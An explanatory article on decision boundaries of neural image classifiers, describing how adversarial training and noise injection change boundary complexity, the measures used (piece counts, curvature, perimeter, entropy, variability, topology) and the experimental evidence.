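# Why adversarial training and noise injection simplify decision boundaries, and what they cost in accuracy

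## What are decision boundaries, adversarial training and noise injection?

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes from one class to another. Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable weights. A tiny, carefully chosen change to an input can push it across a neural network's decision boundary. Adversarial training and noise injection are two remedies for this weakness. In adversarial training, the network learns from examples altered by the most damaging small change an attacker can find for each one. In noise injection, it learns from examples altered at random.

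### The boundary of a classifier

Two clouds of points in the plane illustrate the main ideas. Class +1 is centered at (0.6, 0.8) and class −1 at (−0.6, −0.8). Both clouds are round and Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate, and the classes are equally common. A classifier computes the score f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ and predicts +1 when the score is positive and −1 when it is negative. Its decision boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 0, midway between the clouds.

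Such a set, the points where a function takes one particular value, is called a level set. Multiplying f by ten makes every score ten times larger but doesn't move the line. Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023) therefore conclude in *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* that a penalty on the size of the function may not affect the boundary, so anyone who cares about the boundary has to look at it directly. With more than two classes, a network computes one score per class, called a logit, and returns the class with the highest score. The boundary then consists of the inputs where the two highest scores tie.

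The margin of a correctly classified input is its distance to the nearest point of the boundary. For a straight boundary, this is the absolute value of the score divided by the length of the weight vector. The point (1, 0.5) has a score of 5 and the weight vector (3, 4) has length 5, so the margin is 1. Neural networks have no such formula, so researchers have to search for the nearest boundary point. Some papers also use "margin" for the gap between the true class's logit and its strongest rival's. This is a different quantity, because doubling all the logits doubles the gap without moving the boundary.

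Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a classifier gets right. The Bayes classifier has the highest possible clean accuracy for a given data distribution. It answers +1 wherever the probability of class +1, given the input, is at least one half. In the example, that probability is exactly one half along the line, so the line is the Bayes classifier's decision boundary and no other rule can beat its 97.7% accuracy. The other 2.3% of points fall on the wrong side of the line, and their position alone can't identify their class.

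Suppose we train a large neural network on 600 of these points. About 14 of them will lie on the wrong side of the line. The network can fit those 14 only by bending its boundary around them, and each bend makes the boundary more complex and the classifier slightly less accurate on new points.

Unlike the clouds, classes of photographs hardly overlap, because a picture of a cat is practically never also a picture of a dog. Piwek and colleagues note that in this case infinitely many boundaries have zero error, and only some of them are robust. Clean accuracy alone therefore does not determine which boundary a network learns, so the training method can have a large influence.

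### Adversarial examples and budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the explanation that best fits the two-dimensional example above. When an attacker changes every coordinate by ε in whichever direction hurts the classifier, a linear classifier's score moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 7ε in that example. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 coordinates (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so thousands of imperceptible changes add up to a large change in the score.

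To say how small a perturbation is, one needs a norm, and two are in common use:

- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, however many coordinates change.

The attacker's budget, ε, is the largest perturbation allowed in the chosen norm. In the plane, an ℓ2 budget lets the attacker move a point anywhere within a disc, and an ℓ∞ budget anywhere within a square. The same point can look safer under one norm than under the other. Moving the point (1, 0.5) to the line takes an ℓ2 perturbation of 1, but an ℓ∞ perturbation of only 5/7 (about 0.71), because the ℓ∞ norm lets the attacker move both coordinates by that amount at once.

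For images, the most common budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1, so one level is 1/255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every colour value by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the full range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses this budget for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Its ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. For comparison, a CIFAR-10 perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74.

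Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right whatever the attacker does within the budget. In the two-cloud example with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, only points on the correct side of the line and more than 0.5 from it count, so robust accuracy is 84.1%, against a clean accuracy of 97.7%. For neural networks, nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly at a useful scale, and Croce and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead report accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, which is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, so a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is. To reduce that risk, Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks in turn and tries each new one on the inputs that survived the last.

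Robustness can also be measured purely geometrically, by the average margin (distance to the decision boundary) over the data. Unlike robust accuracy, this measure doesn't require a perturbation budget. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) reviews both measures.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that is large when the classifier is wrong or unsure. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst input within reach of each example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

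$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the weights, x an input, y its correct label, δ the perturbation, L the loss, and 𝔼 the average over the data. The attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most (the inner maximum), and the trainer looks for weights that keep even that loss low (the outer minimum).

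The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes the least computation of any method for tackling the inner problem. One FGSM training step goes as follows.

1. Take a small batch of training examples and compute the loss on each.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss.
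3. Move every coordinate by the full ε in that direction: x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).
4. Compute the loss on the moved inputs with the original labels, and update the weights to reduce it.

With ε = 0.5, the attack subtracts 0.5 from both coordinates of the point (1, 0.5), which belongs to class +1. The point moves to (0.5, 0) and its score drops from 5 to 1.5, so the classifier is still right. With ε = 0.8, the point moves to (0.2, −0.3) and its score drops to −0.6, so the classifier is wrong. For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst case within the square. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an even mix of the ordinary loss and the loss on the attacked inputs, while Mądry and colleagues trained on the attacked inputs alone.

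A neural network's loss is not linear, and one big step may miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any point that has left the square (or disc) around the original input back to its edge. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget. PGD replaces items 2 and 3 of the training step above. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of 2 levels on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (Asante, Tetteh and colleagues, 2026) uses a current setting of 10 steps of 2 levels with the same budget. Ten such steps cover 20 levels, enough to cross the whole allowed range of 16.

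The extra steps matter for training as well as for testing. Mądry and colleagues found that, with large budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples overfitted to that attack and had no robustness against PGD. They also had to justify the update in step 4, since the worst-case input changes when the weights do. Danskin's theorem says that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst-case input can be used to lower the worst-case loss. The networks they used do not strictly meet the theorem's conditions, so they relied on the observation that the loss still fell steadily.

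Adversarial training with PGD takes longer than ordinary training because each PGD step needs its own pass through the network. Asante and colleagues measured 18.7 minutes for PGD training of one CIFAR-10 network, compared with 3.3 minutes for ordinary training. Even so, researchers widely regard adversarial training as the most effective practical way to make a network robust, according to *Robust Alignment* (2026).

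### Noise injection

Noise injection replaces the attacker with chance. For every example, at every training step, the trainer draws a fresh perturbation from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, adds it to the input, and trains on the result with the original label. Some versions add the noise to a hidden layer of the network instead. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\, L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

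Noise injection differs from adversarial training only in the inner operation, which is an average instead of a maximum. The idea is much older than adversarial training, and *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) traces it to work by Holmström and Koistinen in 1992. It also adds little computation, since drawing random numbers requires no extra pass through the network.

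The worst case and the average case differ greatly at the point (1, 0.5), whose margin is 1. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget slightly above 1 can flip its label every time. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.4 flips it about 0.6% of the time, because the noise must move the point more than 1 towards the line, which is 2.5 standard deviations.

In high dimensions, random noise must be far longer than an adversarial perturbation to change the label. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 14, nearly thirty times the usual ℓ2 budget. If the nearest stretch of boundary is flat, almost all of that length runs parallel to it, and the noise moves the image only about 0.25 towards or away from it. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) showed in *Robustness of classifiers* that when the boundary is flat enough, a random perturbation must be on the order of √d times as long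 as the margin to change the label, where d is the number of coordinates. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55.

A network can withstand heavy random noise and still fail against a tiny attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether training with noise would fix this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Without any defence, their network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training with a random ±ε on each pixel left the error at 86.2%, while adversarial training cut it to 17.9%. They described adversarial training as a search for the hardest cases among all the noisy inputs. Noise injection is therefore a weak defence against an attacker, at least when the noise level is comparable to the attack. These error rates don't show how noise injection affects the shape of the boundary.

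Noise can also be added at prediction time, which is easy to confuse with adding it during training. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, feed a trained classifier many noisy copies of the same input and return the label that wins the vote. This produces a new "smoothed" classifier with its own boundary. In a two-class problem where the winning label has probability p, no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the smoothed classifier's answer, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. Smoothing leaves a straight boundary unchanged, and at the point (1, 0.5) with σ = 0.4, p is 99.4% and the guaranteed radius is 1, exactly the margin.

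Training with noise, by contrast, changes the network's weights and produces an ordinary classifier that gives one answer per input, without a vote. Cohen and colleagues use both methods because a network trained without noisy images may not label them correctly.

### Two claims about the methods

Piwek and colleagues report that adversarial training and noise injection simplify the decision boundary by reducing the number of flat pieces that make it up. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that adversarially trained networks have less curved boundaries. Mądry and colleagues expected the reverse, arguing that a boundary that has to avoid a whole square around every data point can be "significantly more complicated" than one that only separates the points.

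The other claim is that robustness lowers clean accuracy. In Asante and colleagues' experiments, PGD training reduced the same CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy from 83.5% to 73.9%. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust networks with ordinarily trained ones of the same or similar architecture, also shows a substantial loss. Clean accuracy also fell with more noise in Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ImageNet classifiers, which use noise both in training and at prediction, from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

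## How is the complexity of a decision boundary measured?

Researchers have measured the complexity of a decision boundary by counting its flat pieces, measuring how sharply it bends and how long it is, and testing how much it moves when the training data change. These measures can rank the same two boundaries in opposite orders, so the claim that adversarial training or noise injection simplifies the boundary means little without a stated measure.

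### Why measure the boundary and not the function?

Learning theory usually measures the complexity of the score function f, for example by its largest value or the size of its weights. As the two-cloud example showed, rescaling f doesn't move its boundary, so f can have a norm close to zero and still have a very complicated boundary.

Conversely, two functions can be nearly equal and still disagree about every label. Suppose we flip each training label with probability 49%. The probability of seeing +1 is then 51% on the +1 side of the true boundary and 49% on the other side. A function that returns 49% on the first side and 51% on the second is off by only two percentage points, yet it picks the wrong class everywhere. Piwek and colleagues use this kind of case to argue that classification is about estimating a set, the region where the answer is +1. If a classifier gets that region right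 except on 1% of inputs, its error is at most one percentage point above the Bayes classifier's.

In distillation experiments, a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a robust "teacher". Matching those outputs isn't enough to make the student robust, whatever its size. I wouldn't read too much into this, because the student matches the teacher only on the training inputs, and two functions that agreed everywhere would have the same decision boundary.

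In their own experiments, robust training raised the sum of squared weights while it lowered the number of boundary pieces.

### Counting flat pieces

In many networks, each neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), a function called the rectified linear unit (ReLU). Such a network divides the input space into regions. Within each region, the same neurons have non-zero output, so the network is an affine function (a linear function plus a constant) and any decision boundary there is flat. The number of boundary pieces is the number of these flat segments.

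The number of regions is a different quantity, because the boundary crosses only some of them. This number grows quickly even in tiny networks. In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026), networks with two inputs and one hidden layer of 16 neurons have 137 regions, the most that 16 straight lines can divide a plane into. With three such layers, the average is about 1,141.

Piwek and colleagues count the boundary pieces exactly using tropical geometry, a branch of algebra in which taking a maximum replaces addition and addition replaces multiplication. An earlier paper, *Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), had only shown that the boundary lies inside a larger set of flat pieces, which gives an upper bound on the count.

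1. Write the network as F − G, where F and G are each the maximum of finitely many affine functions. This always works, layer by layer: split the weights into positive and negative parts and use the identity max(u − v, 0) = max(u, v) − v.
2. Turn every affine function a·x + b into the point (a, b). These points live in the dual space, which has one more dimension than the input. Call the points from F the set P and the points from G the set N.
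3. Find the upper hull of all the points together, which is the top surface of the smallest convex shape that contains them. A point below this surface stands for an affine function that never reaches the maximum.
4. Count the edges of the upper hull that join a point of P to a point of N. Each one corresponds to one flat piece of the boundary.

The last step works because the boundary is the set where F = G. On this set, the largest function from P equals the largest from N, and an edge of the upper hull corresponds exactly to a pair of functions that tie for the overall maximum.

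The one-dimensional network f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) − 1 equals |x| − 1, so F is the maximum of −x and x, and G is the constant 1. P therefore contains (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and N contains (0, 1). The upper hull has two edges, which meet at (0, 1). Both join P to N, so the boundary consists of two points. The left edge corresponds to the tie −x = 1, at x = −1, and the right edge to the tie x = 1. For f(x) = |x| + 1, P contains (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and N contains (0, 0), which lies below the hull. The hull's only edge joins two points of P, so there is no boundary, which is consistent with f never being zero.

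The same construction works in the plane. For f = |x₁| + |x₂| − 1, the hull is a pyramid with four points of P at its base and one point of N at its peak. The four edges that meet at the peak correspond to the sides of the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| = 1. The base edges correspond to creases in F outside the diamond, and the algorithm ignores them.

The number of points limits this method. Each layer requires Minkowski sums, which add every point of one set to every point of another. For a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, half with positive and half with negative output weights, and inputs with thousands of coordinates, P and N can each contain 2⁵⁰ points (about 10¹⁵), none of them below the hull. Piwek and colleagues call the method impractical for large models, and their own networks had two inputs and two hidden layers of at most 30 neurons.

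A much faster exact method is unlikely. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) proves that counting regions is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless a widely believed conjecture fails. Counting boundary pieces is hard too, because for any network f(x), the decision boundary of f(x) − y, where y is an extra input, is the graph of f, which has one flat piece for every region of f.

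Region counts from different papers may not be comparable, because papers define a region differently. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in use, and one small function in their paper has three to seven regions depending on the definition. Piwek and colleagues count two neighbouring regions separately even when the network computes the same affine function on both, whereas some other authors count them as one.

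A piece count also leaves out how long each piece is and how the pieces fit together, as Piwek and colleagues acknowledge. Two pieces that meet at a barely visible angle count as much as two that form a sharp spike.

### Curvature

Curvature measures how strongly the boundary bends at a point. Let F now be the difference between the logits of two classes, so that the boundary between them is the set F = 0. The gradient of F is perpendicular to the boundary. Moving along the boundary turns this perpendicular, and the shape operator is the linear map that gives the rate of turning for each direction of movement. Its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures. With d input coordinates there are d − 1 of them, one for each independent direction along the boundary. Up to a choice of sign, the curvature in a direction t of length 1 along the boundary is

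$$\kappa(t) = \frac{t^{\top} H\, t}{\|\nabla F\|}$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F.

For a circle of radius r, F = x₁² + x₂² − r². On the circle the gradient has length 2r and H is twice the identity matrix, so the curvature is 2/(2r) = 1/r. A circle of radius 0.5 has curvature 2, a circle of radius 10 has curvature 0.1, and a straight line has curvature 0. A cylinder of radius r in three dimensions has two principal curvatures, 1/r around it and 0 along its length.

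Many papers report the mean curvature, which is the average of the principal curvatures. In high dimensions, this average can hide strong curvature in a few directions. A CIFAR-10 boundary with curvature 10 in five directions and 0 in the other 3,066 has a mean curvature of only about 0.016. Positive and negative curvatures also cancel in the average. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, therefore report the individual principal curvatures as well. They found both positive and negative values at every boundary point they examined.

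They tested their formula on spheres of radius r, where every principal curvature should be 1/r, and concluded that earlier formulas were wrong. Their objection to one of these, from a 2016 paper by Ben Poole and colleagues, is minor. On a sphere of radius 0.1 in ten dimensions, where the true value is 10, the reported average error is 1. That error would result if nine curvatures were exactly right and the tenth were a spurious zero for the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and dropping the zero fixes the formula. Another earlier formula, which omits a normalization, gave average errors between about 31,000 and 150,000 on spheres of radius 10, where the true value is 0.1.

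A ReLU network's decision boundary is made of flat pieces, so however crumpled it is, its curvature is zero inside each piece and undefined at the creases. Paiton and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks with a smoother activation function. Other researchers estimate second derivatives from how much the gradient changes over a short step, so their result depends on the step's length.

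Lei, He and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, reject curvature as a measure of complexity. They argue that high curvature results from a hard task, and that geometric properties are too difficult to estimate in a huge input space. The first objection matters for comparing different datasets, but much less for comparing two training methods on the same data. Later measurements by Paiton and colleagues on CIFAR-10 weaken the second objection.

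### Perimeter

The perimeter is the boundary's total length, or its surface area when the input has more than two dimensions. Researchers often weight it by how much data lies nearby, because a stretch of boundary far from any data doesn't affect accuracy or robustness.

Nobody can directly compute the surface area of a boundary in 3,072 dimensions, but we can thicken the boundary and measure the volume of the resulting layer. A circle of radius 1 thickened by ε on each side becomes a ring of area 4πε, which is the circle's perimeter, 2π, times the ring's width, 2ε. Hermann Weyl's 1939 formula extends this to higher dimensions, with correction terms for curvature that vanish as ε shrinks.

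In *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) estimate how much of a neural network's decision boundary lies near the data. They draw random points close to the training images, attack each with FGSM using a very small perturbation size ε, and record the share whose predicted label changes. This share is roughly proportional to that amount. The sampling error depends on the number of points, not the input dimension, and with 10,000 points the standard error is at most half a percentage point. FGSM can miss a boundary within ε of a point, so the estimate is a lower bound.

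When Burfitt and colleagues varied the amount of dropout, a technique that randomly disables neurons during training, convolutional networks with smaller decision boundaries had higher test accuracy, but the relationship was less stable in fully connected networks. Perimeter also matters in the theory of adversarial training because an attacker who can shift inputs by up to ε can change the classification of the share of data within ε of the boundary.

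### The spread of boundary points

Guan and Loew (2020), in *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks*, sample the boundary and measure how the sample spreads. They pick one training example from each class and search along the straight line between the two for the point where the prediction changes. Repeating this for many pairs gives a cloud of boundary points. Principal component analysis then finds the cloud's main directions, with an eigenvalue λᵢ for the variance along each. The complexity score is the entropy of these eigenvalues, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

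$$-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

Here n is the number of input coordinates. If all the points lie on a straight line in the plane, one eigenvalue accounts for all the variance and the score is 0. If 90% of the variance lies in one direction and 10% in the other, the score is 0.47.

Points spread evenly around a circle get the maximum score of 1, although more complex boundaries are possible. A lumpy circle scores about the same as a smooth one. Guan and Loew therefore also compute the score locally, using one example of the first class and a few neighbouring examples of the second, and average over thousands of such groups. They acknowledge that even the local score can be low for a lumpy boundary if the sampled points line up.

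The score can also be high for a flat boundary when there are more than two inputs. In three dimensions, a flat boundary sampled evenly in all directions has two equal eigenvalues and one zero, and scores 0.63. In 30 dimensions, it scores 0.99. The score therefore depends at least as much on how many directions the sampled points spread in as on how much the boundary bends. In Guan and Loew's experiments on medical records and on photographs of cats and dogs, lower local scores went with higher test accuracy, but the experiments compared only five networks, with different architectures.

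### Variability

Lei and colleagues measure how much the boundary changes when training changes, rather than its geometry. Their first measure, algorithm variability, is the probability that two networks trained on the same data with different random seeds give different labels to a new input. High variability guarantees errors, because two different labels for the same input can't both be right. If the two networks disagree on 19% of inputs, their average error is at least 1 − √(1 − 0.19), or 10%.

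The second measure, data variability, compares a network trained on the full training set S with one trained on a subset S_η that contains only a share η of the examples:

$$D(\eta) = \inf_{S_\eta \subset S}\; \Pr\big[f_{S}(x) \neq f_{S_\eta}(x)\big]$$

The infimum selects the best subset of that size. If D(0.2) = 0.05, a well-chosen fifth of the data is enough to reproduce the network's answers on 95% of inputs. Lei and colleagues consider such a boundary simple because it depends on few examples, and on this basis they conclude that adversarial training makes boundaries more complex. Finding the best subset is intractable, so they use a heuristic to rank the examples by importance and keep the top share.

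Algorithm variability measures how stable a boundary is across training runs, and a stable boundary need not have a simple shape. An intricate boundary has no algorithm variability if every run reproduces it, while a straight boundary can shift between runs if the data are scarce.

### Topology

Topological measures count features that survive any stretching or bending. Betti numbers count the separate parts, tunnels and enclosed voids in a shape. *Neural Persistence* (2018) gives the example of a circle, which has one part and one tunnel, and a filled disc, which has one part and no tunnels. *On Characterizing the Capacity of Neural Networks using Algebraic Topology* (2018) compares the decision regions of networks in this way, and *Topology of deep neural networks* (2020) relies entirely on Betti numbers.

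Plain Betti numbers are unstable when computed from a finite sample of points, so researchers use persistent homology, which tracks topological features over a range of scales and records how long each lasts. Persistent homology works poorly in high dimensions because the distances between points become nearly equal, as Burfitt and colleagues explain. Topology also doesn't capture changes that adversarial training might make to a boundary without cutting or joining it, such as flattening a bend.

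### When the measures disagree

Four closed curves around the same center show how much measures of complexity can differ. The square and the 100-sided polygon have their corners on a circle of radius 1. The star has 100 edges, and its corners alternate between distances of 1 and 0.8 from the center.

| Boundary | Flat pieces | Perimeter | Curvature | Entropy score | Parts, tunnels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
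| Square | 4 | 5.66 | 0 except at corners | 1 | 1, 1 |
| 100-sided polygon | 100 | 6.28 | 0 except at corners | 1 | 1, 1 |
| Circle | no flat pieces | 6.28 | 1 everywhere | 1 | 1, 1 |
| 100-edged star | 100 | 20.8 | 0 except at corners | 1 | 1, 1 |

The polygon is almost indistinguishable from the circle. It is only 11% longer than the square but has 25 times as many pieces. The star has as many pieces as the polygon and is more than three times as long. All four curves have the same Betti numbers and the same entropy score, computed from points spread evenly along each curve.

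A larger ReLU network can approximate the same circle with a polygon that has more sides, so piece counts can be compared fairly only between networks of the same size. Curvature estimates based on gradient changes also depend on the step size. On the polygon, a step within one side gives a curvature of 0, while a step across several sides gives roughly the circle's curvature of 1.

The complexity of a boundary also depends on the space in which it is measured. Yao (2022), in *The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component*, plotted the boundary between cats and dogs using the features that a CIFAR-10 network computes just before its output, and found it almost straight. In that space the boundary between two classes is flat for any network whose last layer is linear, trained or untrained, because each logit is a weighted sum of the features. Yao's plots therefore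 show how well the features separate the classes. Attackers change pixels, and the boundary in pixel space can be far more complex.

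## Do the two methods produce simpler boundaries in experiments?

Adversarial training produces simpler boundaries by the two measures that researchers have applied to it most carefully. The boundary has fewer flat pieces on small synthetic problems and less curvature around photographs. The evidence for noise injection comes only from toy problems, and on one of them the effect is no larger than chance could produce.

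### Flat pieces on two-dimensional data

Piwek and colleagues ran their exact count on networks trained on two datasets. The easier one consists of nine round clusters, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, whose centers form a 3 × 3 grid with a spacing of 1. The harder one consists of two interleaved spiral arms, one per class, with 300 training points each. Each arm winds twice around the center, and one is the other rotated by half a turn. The networks had two hidden layers, with 10 neurons per layer for the clusters and 30 per layer for the spirals.

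The experiments compared plain training, noise injection and adversarial training with FGSM under an ℓ∞ budget. All three minimize the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class. The noise level and the budget were both 0.1 for the clusters and 0.01 for the spirals, where 0.01 is roughly the size of the margin. Each figure below is an average over 10 networks, with the standard deviation in brackets where reported. The last column shows how well predictions hold up under random noise twice as strong as the training noise.

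| Data | Training | Boundary pieces | All pieces | Sum of squared weights | Clean accuracy (%) | Stability under noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | Plain | 43 (5.3) | 190 (24) | 57 (3.6) | 100 | 96.4 |
| Clusters | Noise | 41 (3.1) | 216 (26) | 67 (2.6) | 100 | 97.0 |
| Clusters | Adversarial | 36 (4.6) | 172 | 73 (2.1) | 100 | 97.2 |
| Spirals | Plain | 377 (31) | 1,915 (207) | 283 (11) | 93.60 (1.8) | 94.3 (2.2) |
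| Spirals | Noise | 272 (33) | 1,493 (114) | 322 (17) | 99.15 (0.56) | 98.1 (0.51) |
| Spirals | Adversarial | 259 (21) | 1,241 (135) | 356 (19) | 99.35 (0.38) | 98.9 (0.36) |

Both methods simplify the boundary on the spirals. Noise injection removes 28% of the boundary pieces and adversarial training removes 31%. With 10 networks per method, both drops are at least seven times their standard error, which is the uncertainty in a difference between two averages. The two methods differ from each other by 13 pieces, about one standard error, so it is unclear which one simplifies the boundary more.

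Clean accuracy rises on the spirals, the reverse of the usual trade-off. Plain training sometimes missed the spiral shape, which pulls its average down to 93.6%. The extra boundary pieces don't seem to come only from those failed runs, because a plainly trained network can solve the task and still have a needlessly complex boundary. In one pair of networks that Piwek and colleagues plot, the plainly trained one reached 99.65% accuracy with 491 boundary pieces, while the adversarially trained one reached 100% with 254. The gap in pieces between these two is about twice the average gap, so the pair overstates the typical difference.

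The effect is much weaker on the clusters. Noise injection lowers the piece count from 43 to 41, a drop well within one standard deviation and about equal to the standard error of the difference. Adversarial training lowers it to 36, a drop of about three standard errors, so the effect is probably real but small. The piece count also doesn't capture some visible differences. The three cluster boundaries that Piwek and colleagues plot look clearly different but have similar counts of 46, 41 and 40.

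On the clusters, noise injection raised the function's total number of pieces from 190 to 216, while its boundary stayed about the same. On the spirals, the total number of pieces and the number of boundary pieces fell together. Because the boundary crosses each piece of the function at most once, dividing boundary pieces by all pieces gives the share that the boundary passes through. That share is about a fifth for all three kinds of training, which suggests that on the spirals the boundary became simpler roughly in proportion to the function as a whole.

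Piwek and colleagues say the weights stay at about the same level on the spirals, but in their table the sum of squared weights grows by 14% with noise and by 26% with adversarial training.

The experiment has limits beyond its size. Piwek and colleagues fixed the random seed for drawing the spiral data, so the standard deviations appear to reflect different starting weights, not different samples of points. The robustness score uses random noise, which favors networks trained on random noise, and the tables don't include accuracy under attack. Across training methods, fewer pieces correlated with more robustness, but the researchers had no practical way to reduce the number of pieces directly and test whether that increased robustness.

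### How the count changes during training

A network's boundary starts out simple. Before training, the spiral networks averaged 90 boundary pieces (standard deviation 61) out of 2,432 pieces in all. Training then adds pieces to the boundary while removing them from the function. The boundary count typically rises to a peak, falls again and levels off. The total count and the sum of squared weights follow similar curves but peak earlier, usually the weights first and then the total. Noise injection and adversarial training keep this order and widen the gaps between the peaks. Stopping training early could therefore leave the boundary near its most complex point, even after the weights have settled.

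Piwek and colleagues see a parallel with an earlier study of linear regions close to individual data points, *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020), although the changes there came in a different order. The estimated number of regions around the data fell over the first several epochs (passes through the training set) and then rose. The two results are compatible because regions near a data point and pieces of the boundary are different.

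The late fall in the boundary count seems to depend on weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. When Piwek and colleagues switched it off in plain training, both piece counts flattened early and hardly changed once the network had fitted the training data, while the weights kept growing. They found this surprising, since shrinking a ReLU network's weights does not by itself rearrange its pieces. One plausible explanation is that without weight decay, training can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss just by scaling up the network's scores, which does not move the boundary. Weight decay penalizes this scaling, so lowering the loss further requires moving the pieces.

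All the averages in the table come from training with weight decay. The published curves without it cover only plain training, so they do not show whether noise injection and adversarial training would still simplify the boundary without weight decay.

### Curvature around photographs

Nobody can count the boundary pieces of a full-size image classifier, so the evidence on photographs comes from measuring the boundary's distance from images and its curvature. Paiton and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 networks for CIFAR-10, one trained on ordinary images and the other on adversarial examples with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. They picked 100 test images, ten per class, that both networks classify correctly, and mapped the boundary around each image.

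1. An attack looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label and keeps every pixel value valid.
2. The attack runs again, but the new perturbation has to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. After 50 rounds, the perturbations span an "adversarial subspace", a 50-dimensional slice of the input space in which the boundary comes close to the image.
3. Within the subspace, they draw 100 random directions and search along each for the point where the label changes.
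4. For 50 of the images and ten perturbations per image, they compute the principal curvatures at the boundary.

They report each network's accuracy at several distances. Dividing each figure by the network's clean accuracy gives the share of correctly classified images whose boundary lies farther away than that distance.

| ℓ2 distance | Ordinary network, nearest direction | Ordinary network, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, nearest direction | Adversarially trained, tenth direction |
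|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

The typical margin is between 0.1 and 0.25 for the ordinary network and between 0.5 and 1 for the adversarially trained one. Even after adversarial training, at least 28 of the 100 images have a boundary point within the training budget.

For the ordinary network, the boundary in the tenth direction is still within 0.5 of every image. The distance mostly changes smoothly between the 50 directions. Paiton and colleagues take this as evidence against the older ideas that adversarial examples are isolated pockets and that they come from sharp spikes in the boundary. The adversarially trained network's boundary is also more regular in that its distance varies less across the subspace.

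Adversarial training also flattened the boundary, both between an image and its adversarial example and between two test images. The effect was stronger close to the images. Paiton and colleagues plot the curvatures but don't give a single number for the reduction. The ordinary network's boundary tended to have negative mean curvature near the images, which in their convention means it bows away from the image, like a bowl seen from the inside.

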